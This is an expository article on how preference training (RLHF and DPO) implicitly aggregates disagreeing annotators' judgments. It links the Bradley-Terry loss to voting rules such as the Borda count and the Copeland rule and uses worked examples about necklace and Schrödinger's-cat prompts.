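# How Trained Models Aggregate Preferences Across Prompts Without a Voting Rule

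## How many people's comparisons become one scoring function

In preference training, one stage of building a chatbot, a developer adjusts a language model towards answers that people prefer. Usually, paid annotators read two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they like better. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer fits a scoring function to these choices and then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores. Annotators often disagree, and the fitting settles their disagreements even though nobody picks a voting rule. Since about 2023, computer scientists and social choice theorists, who study how groups turn many preferences into one decision, have been working out what rule the fitting amounts to and whether it meets even modest standards for a voting rule.

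The running examples are two prompts from *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which collected annotator disagreements from two datasets of mostly real user prompts. In the first, a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One answer discussed factors to consider in 356 words, and the other said in 53 words that it depends on the person. In the second, a user had overheard the term "Schrodinger's cat" and asked what it meant. One answer brought in the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics, while the other assumed less background. Both pairs of answers come from MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and the annotators split on both. For illustration, we can suppose that three of the four preferred the short necklace answer and three preferred the more technical explanation of the cat.

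### From comparisons to a policy

Write $x$ for a prompt and $y$ for a response. A reward model is a function $r_\theta(x,y)$ that gives every prompt-response pair a number, where $\theta$ stands for the adjustable parameters of a network that all the pairs share. To choose $\theta$, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons, under which the probability that an annotator prefers $y$ to $y'$ depends only on the difference between the two scores:

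$$P_x(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y)-r_\theta(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Each recorded comparison has a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$. Training minimises the following loss, here in the notation of Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of the field:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)}\log\Big(1+e^{-(r_\theta(x,y^+)-r_\theta(x,y^-))}\Big).$$

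A term is close to zero when the preferred response scores far above the rejected one, and large when it scores far below.

For the necklace prompt alone, let $\Delta$ be the short answer's score minus the long one's. The three annotators who preferred the short answer each add $\log(1+e^{-\Delta})$ to the loss, and the fourth adds $\log(1+e^{\Delta})$. The sum is lowest where $\sigma(\Delta)=3/4$, which gives $\Delta=\ln 3\approx 1.1$. A two-two split would give $\Delta=0$. With four votes to none there is no lowest point, and the loss keeps falling as $\Delta$ grows, until the developer stops training or penalises large scores. So with one prompt and two free scores, the fit reproduces the vote share. In practice, the cat comparisons go into the same sum, along with perhaps a hundred thousand others, and one $\theta$ has to produce all the scores, so a change in $\theta$ that improves the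 fit on necklaces may worsen it on cats.

The loss depends only on differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt. Adding 10 to every necklace answer's score would leave the loss unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, points out that the zero level is therefore arbitrary for each prompt. A necklace answer that scores 4 is not necessarily better than a cat answer that scores 2.

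The developer then trains the language model itself. Seen as a policy $\pi$, the model assigns each prompt a probability distribution over responses, and training looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]-\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Here $D$ is a distribution over prompts, $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the model before this stage, and the KL term (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how much the new policy differs from it. If the policy can take any form, the solution is $\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}$. A reward lead of $\ln 3$ therefore multiplies the odds of the short necklace answer by $3^\beta$. If the two answers started out equally likely, then at $\beta=1$ the model gives the short one three times as often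 as the long one, which matches the vote. At $\beta=3$ the ratio is 27 to 1, so the model rarely gives the long answer, even though one annotator in four preferred it and the reward model fit that split accurately.

Developers can also leave out the separate reward model. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. This method fits the policy directly to the comparisons. Rearranging the formula for $\pi^*$ gives the score as $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)}$ plus a constant for the prompt. The constant cancels when one response's score is subtracted from another's for the same prompt, so developers can use the Bradley-Terry loss to train the policy directly on people's comparisons, including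 those that conflict.

### What a three-to-one split stands for

According to Conitzer and colleagues, RLHF methods assume that there is a ground-truth reward function and that human preferences reflect it with some noise. On this view, the fourth annotator read hastily or made a mistake, and more annotators would bring the estimate closer to the truth. This is reasonable when a question has a right answer. Researchers have written extensively about voting as a way to settle questions of fact, and Conitzer and colleagues draw on that work when they argue for asking more people. Halpern and colleagues also acknowledge that the standard methods have worked well on tasks where evaluators largely agree.

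On the rival view, the fourth annotator likes long answers and will keep liking them however many other people the developer asks. The split is then a fact about the population, and someone has to decide what should follow from it. If nobody does, the loss function serves as the rule. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, call loss functions "implicit aggregation rules". Conitzer and colleagues call the result "rather intransparent or flawed".

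The Bradley-Terry loss is the same whether each person errs one time in four or one person in four consistently disagrees with the rest. Distinguishing these cases requires more than one comparison per person, and asking each person about the same pair twice would help.

There is some evidence on which view fits the data better. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found diverging preferences on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, a second dataset of about 12,000 pairs with three to five annotators each. They sorted samples of these disagreements by cause. Factors such as verbosity, complexity and underspecified prompts influenced over 75% of them, while errors in the answers contributed to 14% of the MultiPref cases and 24% of the HelpSteer2 cases. The sorting relies on small hand-labelled samples, and the three authors who checked one another's labels agreed only moderately (a Cohen's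 kappa just under 0.6). Still, it is hard to see how a reply about necklaces could have a "true" length that some annotators misjudged.

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often answer survey questions without holding an opinion, or form one on the spot from the wording. In two RLHF datasets, filtering out highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority's harm classification on 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by over 13 points on a 100-point scale. This is a problem for the view that disagreement is noise, because the inconsistency leaned in particular directions and would not average out. It is also a problem for the view that disagreement reflects settled values. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) adds the case of prompts with several acceptable answers, where a forced choice can make people seem to disagree when they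 would have been content with either option. Real datasets probably contain all of these kinds of disagreement, in proportions that nobody has measured well. The argument for thinking about voting rules requires only that some of the disagreement be real, and there is good evidence that some of it is.

### Voters, alternatives and profiles

In the classical setting of social choice theory, each voter in a fixed set ranks every alternative in a fixed, finite set. The full list of rankings is the profile. A voting rule takes a profile and returns a winner or a collective ranking, and an axiom is a condition that the rule must meet on every profile it may receive. Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that, with three or more alternatives, only a dictatorship works on every profile, returns a complete and transitive ranking, respects unanimous preferences, and orders any two alternatives based only on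 how voters order those two.

Giving up one of Arrow's conditions leaves many rules to choose from, and they can pick different winners from the same rankings. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three alternatives. Four voters rank them ABC, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA. The Borda count gives two points for each first place and one for each second, so C wins with 25 points against 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant runoff first eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. A third method, ranked pairs, elects B.

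Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, set this classical picture beside preference training:

| | Classical social choice | Preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Alternatives | Fixed and finite, such as the candidates in an election | Samples from an infinite but structured space of prompts and completions |
| Input | A fixed set of voters, often with a full ranking from each | Comparisons of some alternatives by evaluators who may not represent the population |
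| Output | One winner, or the top few | A function that scores any alternative, including unseen ones |
| Evaluation | Axioms, or the welfare lost by the rule's choice | Accuracy of the scores, or quality of the resulting policy, over all possible prompts and completions |

In their scheme, an alternative is a whole prompt-response pair, because the reward model has to score any such pair. They also assume that all alternatives are commensurable. This assumption is strong because no annotator ever compares an answer about a necklace with an answer about a cat, and the zero level of each prompt's scores is arbitrary. It seems safer to apply axioms only to responses to the same prompt.

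The row on inputs matters most for what follows, because the profile hardly exists for a typical prompt. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, tabulate three open datasets. HH, an early collection of judgments on helpfulness and harmlessness, has 169,352 comparisons from 115 people, with one annotator per prompt. PRISM drew on 1,500 people, also with one annotator per prompt. Their own dataset, Community Alignment, has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people, and at least ten annotators judged 2,582 of its prompts. They present it as the first preference dataset with such overlap. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 also collected several judgments per prompt, which weakens that claim, but their public versions gave only merged labels until Zhang, Wang and colleagues released the individual ones, and the original HelpSteer2 release left out the pairs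 with high disagreement. Even ten annotators per prompt do not make a profile in the classical sense, because each picked only one answer out of four. Their ranking of the other three is unknown, as is where they would rank any answer they were not shown.

### Where the scores go beyond the votes

A reward model fills these gaps by generalising, which Halpern and colleagues say it has to do in three directions. First, it generalises from the responses that annotators judged to responses they never saw. The policy may answer the necklace question by recommending gold outright, and the reward model will score that answer too. Second, it generalises from the prompts in the dataset to new ones. If a user asks about a watch or a wallet, the scores for that prompt come entirely from judgments on other prompts. Third, it generalises from the sampled annotators to the wider population. In HH, the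 choices of 115 people stand in for those of everyone who will use the model.

In principle, a developer can limit sampling error for people and prompts by drawing both at random from the populations that matter. Unseen responses are a harder case, because training moves the policy towards answers that the starting model rarely wrote. The missing answers are also not missing at random. Zhang, Milli and colleagues sampled answers to everyday prompts from 21 language models and had another model classify the values expressed in them. On average, only 15% of the sets of four answers included one that leaned towards traditional values. In their example, a user writes about struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith, but annotators can't choose such a reply if the model never writes one.

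Dai and Fleisig split preference modelling into two subproblems, generalising from preferences to new outputs and aggregating preferences that conflict, and they observe that RLHF research has worked almost exclusively on the first. But training handles both at once by minimising a single loss over $\theta$, so there is no intermediate stage at which a developer could inspect the collective ranking before the network extends it to other prompts.

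### Three axioms with three voters

Three annotators, Ana, Ben and Carla, are enough to state the axioms that recur in this literature. They rank three answers to the necklace question: L is the long list of factors, S is the short reply that it depends, and G picks gold. Ana's ranking, from best to worst, is L, S, G. Ben's is S, L, G, and Carla's is S, G, L.

All three put S above G. Unanimity, which many papers call Pareto optimality, therefore requires the reward model to give S a higher score than G. It doesn't constrain the scores of L and S, because Ana ranks them differently from the others. Unanimity is one of the weakest conditions on a voting rule. It holds when the model can set each answer's score separately, because the fitted scores then follow the Borda count, but a linear reward model on shared features can violate it.

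Pairwise majority consistency requires more than the previous axiom. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) defines it as the requirement that, whenever some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the scores reproduce that ranking. In the same ballots, a majority (Ben and Carla) prefers S to L, another (Ana and Ben) prefers L to G, and everyone prefers S to G. The ranking S, L, G agrees with all three majorities, so the scores must reproduce it.

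Majority preferences can form a cycle, known as a majority cycle or Condorcet cycle. Suppose Ana keeps her ranking of L, S, G, while Ben switches to S, G, L and Carla to G, L, S. Now Ana and Carla prefer L to S, Ana and Ben prefer S to G, and Ben and Carla prefer G to L. Each person's ranking is coherent, but no set of scores can agree with all three majorities, since L would have to score above itself. Pairwise majority consistency therefore places no requirement on the scores in this case. Minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss with free scores still produces a result, a three-way tie, because each response wins three of its six comparisons.

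### Three readings of "the model satisfies an axiom"

Checking an axiom in an election means looking at the ballots and the result, but for a reward model it is less obvious which ballots to look at. Dai and Fleisig insist that axioms for reward models must separate what holds for all alternatives and voters from what holds only for the alternatives and ballots seen in training. A probabilistic guarantee is a third possible reading.

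The training-set reading covers only recorded comparisons. In Hollender and Kraiczy's basic definition, each voter has a list of comparisons, and unanimity requires the reward model to correctly order every pair that appears in all the lists with the same order. This definition works poorly for human annotators. In a dataset with one annotator per prompt, no pair appears in every list, so any reward model satisfies the axiom. If the axiom instead counts only the people who judged a given pair, every comparison in such a dataset is unanimous, and the model would have to reproduce every label, including mistakes. The definition better suits the voters Hollender and Kraiczy have in mind, which are a handful of written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, that can each be used to rank any pair of answers.

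The every-prompt reading covers the population's actual preferences over every response to every prompt anyone might type. Dai and Fleisig define unanimity this way. If all voters in the population, sampled or not, prefer one alternative to another by more than some margin, the scores must also differ by more than that margin, even for alternatives absent from training. Hollender and Kraiczy likewise extend their definition from a fixed set of candidates to all possible comparisons in the space of embeddings, the vectors of numbers a network uses to represent answers. Translating an axiom can also change it. What Dai and Fleisig call Condorcet consistency is based on voters' average utilities instead of the number of voters who prefer each alternative, so one voter with a strong preference can outweigh two with weak ones.

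A model can meet the every-prompt reading and fail the training-set reading. If 80% of the population prefers one answer, four randomly chosen annotators will all prefer it about 41% of the time, so a pair can be unanimous in the data even though a fifth of the population disagrees. The opposite can also happen if the model gets every unanimous pair in the dataset right but reverses one outside it, such as a pair about watches and wallets.

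The high-probability reading comes from learning theory and tolerates rare failures. Draw a new prompt $x$ from the distribution $D$ of prompts that matter. The requirement is that

$$\Pr_{\text{training data}}\Big[\Pr_{x\sim D}\big[\text{the axiom fails at }x\big]\le\varepsilon\Big]\ge 1-\delta,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the share of prompts on which the developer will accept a failure and $\delta$ is the chance of having drawn an unlucky training set. A model that reverses a unanimous preference on one prompt in 10,000 fails the every-prompt reading outright, but it is well within an $\varepsilon$ of 0.001. A finite dataset can plausibly support a guarantee of this kind. It depends heavily on $D$, though. If $D$ reflects last year's traffic, the guarantee covers last year's questions, and the permitted failures may all fall on the prompts of one small group of users.

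## When each answer has its own score, training follows the Borda count

Suppose a developer gives every answer to every prompt its own freely adjustable score, and has asked so many people that the vote share on every pair of answers is exact. Nobody trains a chatbot this way, but the case shows how the Bradley-Terry loss handles disagreement without the complications of a network's shared parameters. The fitted scores provably rank the answers to each prompt by Borda count.

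### The theorem and its proof

Fix a prompt $x$. For each comparison, the developer draws two answers independently from a distribution $D_x$, and a random member of the population picks the better one. Write $P_x(y\succ z)$ for the share of people who prefer $y$ to $z$, with $P_x(y\succ y)=\tfrac12$, so that an answer drawn against itself counts as a tie. The Borda score of an answer is the probability that a random person prefers it to a randomly drawn competitor:

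$$B(y)=\sum_z D_x(z)\,P_x(y\succ z).$$

If $D_x$ draws all answers equally often, this score produces the same order as the classical Borda count.

With unlimited comparisons, the loss for this prompt becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_x(r)=-\sum_{y,z}D_x(y)\,D_x(z)\,P_x(y\succ z)\,\log\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big).$$

The theorem says that if finite scores $r^*$ minimise this loss, then for any two answers that $D_x$ sometimes draws, $r^*(y)>r^*(y')$ exactly when $B(y)>B(y')$.

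The proof, which Halpern and colleagues give in full, takes two steps. The score $r(y)$ appears in the terms where $y$ wins and in those where it loses. Differentiating both and collecting them gives

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_x}{\partial r(y)}=D_x(y)\sum_z D_x(z)\Big[\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)-P_x(y\succ z)\Big].$$

At the minimum this is zero for every answer, so

$$B(y)=\sum_z D_x(z)\,\sigma\big(r^*(y)-r^*(z)\big).$$

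This means the fitted model predicts the correct average win rate for each answer. For the second step, let $f(t)=\sum_z D_x(z)\,\sigma(t-r^*(z))$. Every term rises with $t$, so $f$ is strictly increasing. The equation becomes $B(y)=f(r^*(y))$, with the same $f$ for all answers, so an answer with a higher Borda score has a higher fitted score.

Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on calculating tournament results, and to Bradley and Terry, who rediscovered it in 1952. These early versions assumed that the win probabilities come from a Bradley-Terry model. Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues (2009), in *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking*, stated the result in nearly its present form. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, restated it for RLHF, where the annotator's identity affects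 the judgment but is not an input to the reward model. They call such missing information hidden context. The term also covers the labelling instruction when a dataset mixes judgments of helpfulness with judgments of harmlessness.

This result requires that a finite minimum exist and that the two answers in each pair be drawn independently. The first condition can fail, as with the four-to-none vote on the necklace answers, so Siththaranjan and colleagues add a penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\sum_y r(y)^2$ on large scores and assume that the developer draws all pairs equally often. The penalty adds a multiple of $r^*(y)$ to the right-hand side of the equation, which still rises with the score, so the order of the answers doesn't change. The second condition matters more. If the developer compares some pairs more often than they would come up in independent draws, each answer has its own version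 of $f$, and average win rates no longer determine the order.

### A majority favourite that loses

Take three answers to the necklace question. A recommends gold, B is the short reply that it depends, and C is the long list of factors. Suppose 60% of people rank them A, B, C because they want a decision or at least a quick reply, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A because they dislike being told what to buy. A wins its majority contests against both B and C by 60 to 40. But against an answer picked at random from the other two, A wins with probability 0.6, B with probability $(0.4+1)/2=0.7$, and C with probability $(0.4+0)/2=0.2$, so training puts B first.

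Solving the equations numerically, with C's score fixed at 0, gives A about 1.24 and B about 1.55. The fitted model then makes these predictions:

| Comparison | Actual share | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| A over C | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| B over C | 1.00 | 0.82 |

The two fitted probabilities for A add up to 1.2, as the actual shares do, but the model is wrong about which of A and B most people prefer. It has only two free score differences to match three vote shares. Optimising the policy can then amplify B's small lead of 0.31. If the starting model gives A and B equally often, the trained model gives B about 21 times as often as A at $\beta=10$.

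*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) works through the same profile with five people and three colours. B gets 7 Borda points, A gets 6 and C gets 2, so the majority's favourite comes second, which the paper calls counterintuitive. But there is a case for this result if steps in a ranking measure how much people care. Each of the 60% places A one step above B, while each of the 40% places B two steps above A, with C in between, so B wins by 80 to 60. The economist Eric Maskin (2025) defends the Borda count along these lines in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*. He argues that Arrow was too strict in requiring a rule to order two alternatives only by how voters order those two, because this rules out any use of the strength of preferences. He shows that a relaxed version of this condition, together with several widely accepted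 axioms, singles out the Borda count.

B is a compromise that no group strongly objects to, which is how Halpern and colleagues describe the typical Borda winner. B is also bland, and they mention the standard complaint that the Borda count rewards blandness.

Steps in a ranking are a crude measure of how strongly people prefer an answer, though. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. The information is a small nuisance to the majority and very valuable to the rest, so including it has the higher average utility. But when the only options are to include it or leave it out, there are no extra steps to count, and the majority wins. They prove that neither the Borda count nor any other deterministic method can always recover the order of average utilities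 from comparisons of this kind, even with unlimited data.

They also point out that people can gain by misreporting their preferences under the Borda count. In the necklace example, A's supporters prefer B to C. If half of them falsely marked C as better, B's score would fall from 0.7 to 0.55 and A would win with 0.6.

### The sampling of competitors

So far the developer has drawn the three answers equally often. Suppose that $D_x$ instead draws A and B 47.5% of the time each and C 5%, and count self-comparisons as half a win. Then

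$$B(\mathrm{A})=0.475\cdot 0.5+0.475\cdot 0.6+0.05\cdot 0.6=0.5525,$$
$$B(\mathrm{B})=0.475\cdot 0.4+0.475\cdot 0.5+0.05\cdot 1=0.4775.$$

Now A wins, although nobody's preferences have changed. More generally, if C comes up with probability $q$ and A and B split the rest equally, A scores $0.55+0.05q$ and B scores $0.45+0.55q$, so A leads only when $q<0.2$. Whether A or B wins therefore depends on how often C comes up, even though everyone prefers B to C.

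This also exposes a weakness in the defence based on strength of preference. The 40% seem to care more about the choice between A and B because they rank C-like answers between the two, and the more of these answers the sampler draws, the more they seem to care. In RLHF the competing answers usually come from a language model, so the weights depend on how often it produces each kind of answer. A developer who replaced the model with one that wrote long lists more often could reverse the ranking of A and B without asking anyone a new question about them.

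### Near-duplicate answers

Language models tend to produce the same few answers in many wordings. Suppose a developer draws evenly from a pool of 40 necklace answers, with 19 versions of A, 19 of B and 2 of C. A wins, as in the last example, which had the same proportions. Adding eight paraphrases of C raises its share to 10 in 48, just over the 20% threshold, and B wins instead.

Voting theorists have long known that the Borda count fails independence of clones, the requirement that extra copies of a candidate not change the outcome. A developer can merge exact copies before training, but paraphrases are harder to catch, so Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, define a version for approximate clones. A training method is robust if, for every set of answers and every tolerance $\delta>0$, there is a distance $\varepsilon>0$ such that adding a new answer within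 $\varepsilon$ of an existing one changes no existing score by more than $\delta$ and gives the new answer a score within $\delta$ of its neighbour's. The definition assumes accurate vote shares both before and after the addition, so it ignores sampling noise. They prove that standard training with a penalty on large scores is not robust in this sense.

Their repair gives each answer $y$ a weight $w(y)$. Represent answers as points in a space $S$, pick a point of $S$ uniformly at random, and find the nearest answer in the dataset. The weight of $y$ is the probability that this nearest answer is $y$. The developer then minimises

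$$-\sum_{y,z}w(y)\,w(z)\,P_x(y\succ z)\,\log\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_y w(y)\,r(y)^2.$$

In their worked example, $S$ is a unit square with answers at three corners, $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, which have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If a near-copy of the last answer is added at $(0.9,1)$, the copy gets a weight of about 0.395 and the original's weight drops to 0.025, while the other two fall only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. The copy and the original together count for about as much as the original did alone. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted loss is robust to approximate clones, provided that each annotator's valuation changes gradually with distance.

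The weighted loss has the same form as the loss in the Borda theorem, with $w$ in place of $D_x$. It ranks answers by their win rate against a competitor drawn according to $w$, which approximates a uniform draw from all of $S$. In the necklace example, if A and B occupy equal regions, B wins when the answers nearest to C fill more than a fifth of the space, and A wins when they fill less. The ranking now depends on the developer's choice of space and distance, and depends little on how many paraphrases the language model happened to write.

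That choice matters because a reply that recommends gold and one that recommends silver can differ by a single word, and an embedding may place them close together even though that word is all the user asked about. Procaccia and colleagues used the unit cube of a high-dimensional embedding space as $S$ in their main experiment, although most points in such a cube probably correspond to no text that anyone would write. They report similar results for other choices of $S$.

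The experiment used one prompt, "Describe Paris". The language model GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and also played three types of annotator who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. The researchers built one preference dataset with added near-duplicates and one without, and trained small neural networks on each. Under the standard loss, romance had the highest average score in the original dataset and art had the highest in the one with near-duplicates. Under the weighted loss, the averages hardly differed between the two datasets. As Procaccia and colleagues acknowledge, the experiment shows that the problem can occur in data designed to produce it, but not how common near-duplicates are in practice.

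### When training does agree with majorities

If standard training can rank a majority's favourite second, it is fair to ask why it has worked as well as it has. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, answer that real datasets rarely contain vote shares such as 60%. A second opinion on each pair would double the cost of labelling, so developers usually pay for one. Xiao and colleagues assume that exactly one person judges every pair of answers to a prompt. Every recorded share is then 0 or 1, and an answer's Borda score is simply the fraction of its contests that it won. If one answer beat all the others, it has the highest score. If the recorded labels agree with some ranking, the first answer in it won against all the others, the next lost only once, and so on, so the scores reproduce the ranking. Training thus satisfies pairwise majority consistency on such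 data. (Labels that fit a ranking perfectly leave the loss without a finite minimum, so the argument needs the penalty on large scores.)

In this theorem, the majority for each pair is a single person's judgement. Suppose a different random person judges each pair of necklace answers. A beats both others in the recorded labels with probability $0.6\times0.6=0.36$. B does so with probability 0.4, since it always beats C. In the remaining 24% of cases, the labels form a cycle and the three scores tie. The fitted scores agree with the labels each time, but A, the population's majority favourite, scores highest in only about a third of such datasets, less often than B. The theorem therefore seems a weak explanation of why RLHF works. It shows that the loss adds no conflict with the labels, but not that the labels represent the majority. Xiao and colleagues regard the agreement as largely an accidental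 result of labelling budgets.

For developers who can afford several annotators per pair, they propose first taking the majority vote on each pair, then training on a single label that records the winner. The proof of the Borda theorem still holds with 1 or 0 in place of each vote share, again with equal weight on every pair. The sum on the left then counts the majority contests that an answer wins, and ranking by this count is the Copeland rule. In the necklace example, A has two wins, B one and C none, so A comes first. Xiao and colleagues prove that the Copeland rule satisfies both unanimity and pairwise majority consistency when every annotator gives a complete ranking. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent developers already reduce their data to majority labels, usually to remove noise.

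The drawback of the Copeland rule is that it counts a 51-to-49 vote as much as a unanimous one, so a large or intense minority has no more influence than a tiny one. Clones can also still change the result. In Ana, Ben and Carla's cycle, L beats S, S beats G and G beats L, so each answer has one win. If we add a paraphrase of G and treat the two versions as tied, S has two wins, each version of G has one and a half, and L still has one.

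### Unanimity, and prompts that nobody judged

All these samplers preserve unanimous preferences, as long as they sometimes draw both answers. Suppose everyone prefers $y$ to $y'$. Since each person's ranking is transitive, anyone who prefers $y'$ to a third answer $z$ also prefers $y$ to $z$. So $y$ does at least as well as $y'$ against every third answer, and strictly better when the two are drawn together. It therefore has a higher Borda score and, by the theorem, a higher fitted score. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) also note in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that the Borda count satisfies unanimity in the classical setting but not pairwise majority consistency.

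The argument relies on complete vote shares from people with coherent rankings, and it can fail when labels are sparse. Xiao and colleagues give an example with three answers and one label for each pair, where the labels form a cycle. The fitted scores are equal, so the model doesn't reproduce the preference in any pair, even though each pair's labels are unanimous because there is only one.

Separate scores give no guidance on a prompt that nobody judged. No term of the loss contains the scores of the answers to the watch-or-wallet question, so any scores fit equally well. The penalty on large scores sets them all to zero, and the policy answers as it did before preference training. Two replies tie even if everyone in the population prefers one to the other. A new reply to the necklace question also scores zero, whatever people think of it. Unanimity therefore holds for the answers that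 people compared but fails on the every-prompt reading. It also fails on the high-probability reading, because nearly every prompt that a future user types will be one that no annotator has seen. To score the watch answers, the developer has to let the necklace comparisons influence them, and the scores are then no longer separate.

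## How a judgment on one prompt changes the answer to another

Shared parameters link the scores of different answers, which Halpern and colleagues call a coupling. The chain rule gives how much one vote on the necklace prompt changes the scores of the watch answers in a single training step.

### One step of training

Take a comparison at prompt $u$, and let its margin $m(u)=r_\theta(u,y^+)-r_\theta(u,y^-)$ be the preferred response's lead in score. The comparison contributes $\log(1+e^{-m(u)})$ to the Bradley-Terry loss. Gradient descent changes the parameters in the direction that reduces this term fastest, by an amount that depends on a learning rate $\eta$:

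$$\Delta\theta=\eta\,\big(1-\sigma(m(u))\big)\,\nabla_\theta m(u).$$

If the step is small, the score of any response $y$ to any prompt $x$ changes by about the inner product of its own gradient with $\Delta\theta$:

$$\Delta r_\theta(x,y)\approx\eta\,\big(1-\sigma(m(u))\big)\,\big\langle\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y),\,\nabla_\theta m(u)\big\rangle.$$

The learning rate scales every change equally. The middle factor is the probability the model still gives to the opposite judgment. It equals 0.5 when the two responses are tied, about 0.05 when the preferred one leads by 3, and about 0.95 when it trails by 3. A comparison the model already fits well therefore has little effect on any score. The inner product is large when the parameter changes that widen the margin at $u$ also raise the score at $x$. It can also be zero or negative.

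Scores only matter relative to other answers to the same prompt, so the margin between two responses at $x$ is more useful to track. The margin has the same formula, with $K(x,u)=\langle\nabla_\theta m(x),\nabla_\theta m(u)\rangle$ as the last factor. $K$ is a version of the empirical neural tangent kernel, where a kernel is a function that measures how similar two inputs are. Two prompts are similar in this sense if training on one moves the margin at the other, even if a person would see no resemblance.

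Suppose the score is a weighted sum of two features, brevity and technical detail, so that the gradient of a margin is the difference between the two answers' features. Let this difference be $(1,0)$ for the short necklace answer over the long one, $(0.9,0.1)$ for a short watch answer over a long one, and $(-0.5,1)$ for the technical cat answer over the plain one. With $\eta=0.1$ and all scores at zero, one vote for the short necklace answer raises the short watch answer's margin by $0.1\times0.5\times0.9=0.045$. It also lowers the technical cat answer's margin by 0.025, because that answer is longer than the plain one.

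With separate scores, $K(x,u)$ is zero for any two different prompts, because no parameter affects both.

### Measurements on language models

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, derived the corresponding formula for a language model, which outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. For a single output token, one training step on prompt $u$ changes the log-probabilities at prompt $x$ by

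$$\Delta\log\pi_t(\cdot\mid x)\approx-\eta\,\mathcal{A}_t(x)\,\mathcal{K}_t(x,u)\,\mathcal{G}_t(u).$$

Here $\mathcal{G}_t$ is the gap between the model's current output and the target, and $\mathcal{K}_t$ is a matrix of similarities between the two prompts. $\mathcal{A}_t$ accounts for the constraint that probabilities sum to one, so raising one token's probability lowers others. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), one such term raises the preferred response and another lowers the rejected one. Both are multiplied by $1-a$, where $a$ is the logistic function of the current margin, which is the same discount for comparisons the model already fits. A reward model outputs a single number, so it doesn't need $\mathcal{A}_t$.

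Ren and Sutherland first illustrated the formula on handwritten digits. Training on an image of a 4 also raised the probability of the label "4" for images of a 9, which look similar. They then trained Pythia models (410 million to 2.8 billion parameters) and Qwen1.5 models (0.5 and 1.8 billion) on 5,000-example samples from HH and from UltraFeedback, whose preference labels come from GPT-4. Every 25 updates, they measured the probability the model assigned to various answers to 500 of the training prompts.

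In supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to reproduce given answers, the researchers also tracked how likely the model was to answer one training prompt with the answer to another. These mismatched answers became steadily more likely, though more slowly than the right answer did. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this could explain some hallucinations, in which a model answers one question with phrases or facts from the answer to another.

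Ren and Sutherland tracked how DPO changed the probability of rewordings of the preferred and rejected answers that never appeared in training. The rewordings of preferred answers lost probability more slowly than those of rejected answers, so the annotators' judgment carried over to text that nobody had judged. But the preferred answers themselves also lost probability. The probability moved to whatever output was already most likely under the model. When Ren and Sutherland picked the most likely token at each position, the log-probability of the resulting text rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs (passes through the data). They call this the squeezing effect, and they reduced it by fine-tuning the model on both the preferred and the rejected answers before DPO.

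The squeezing effect matters for any axiom that concerns only the judged pair. The model can rank a unanimously preferred answer above its rival, as unanimity requires, while making both less likely and shifting probability to an answer that no annotator saw.

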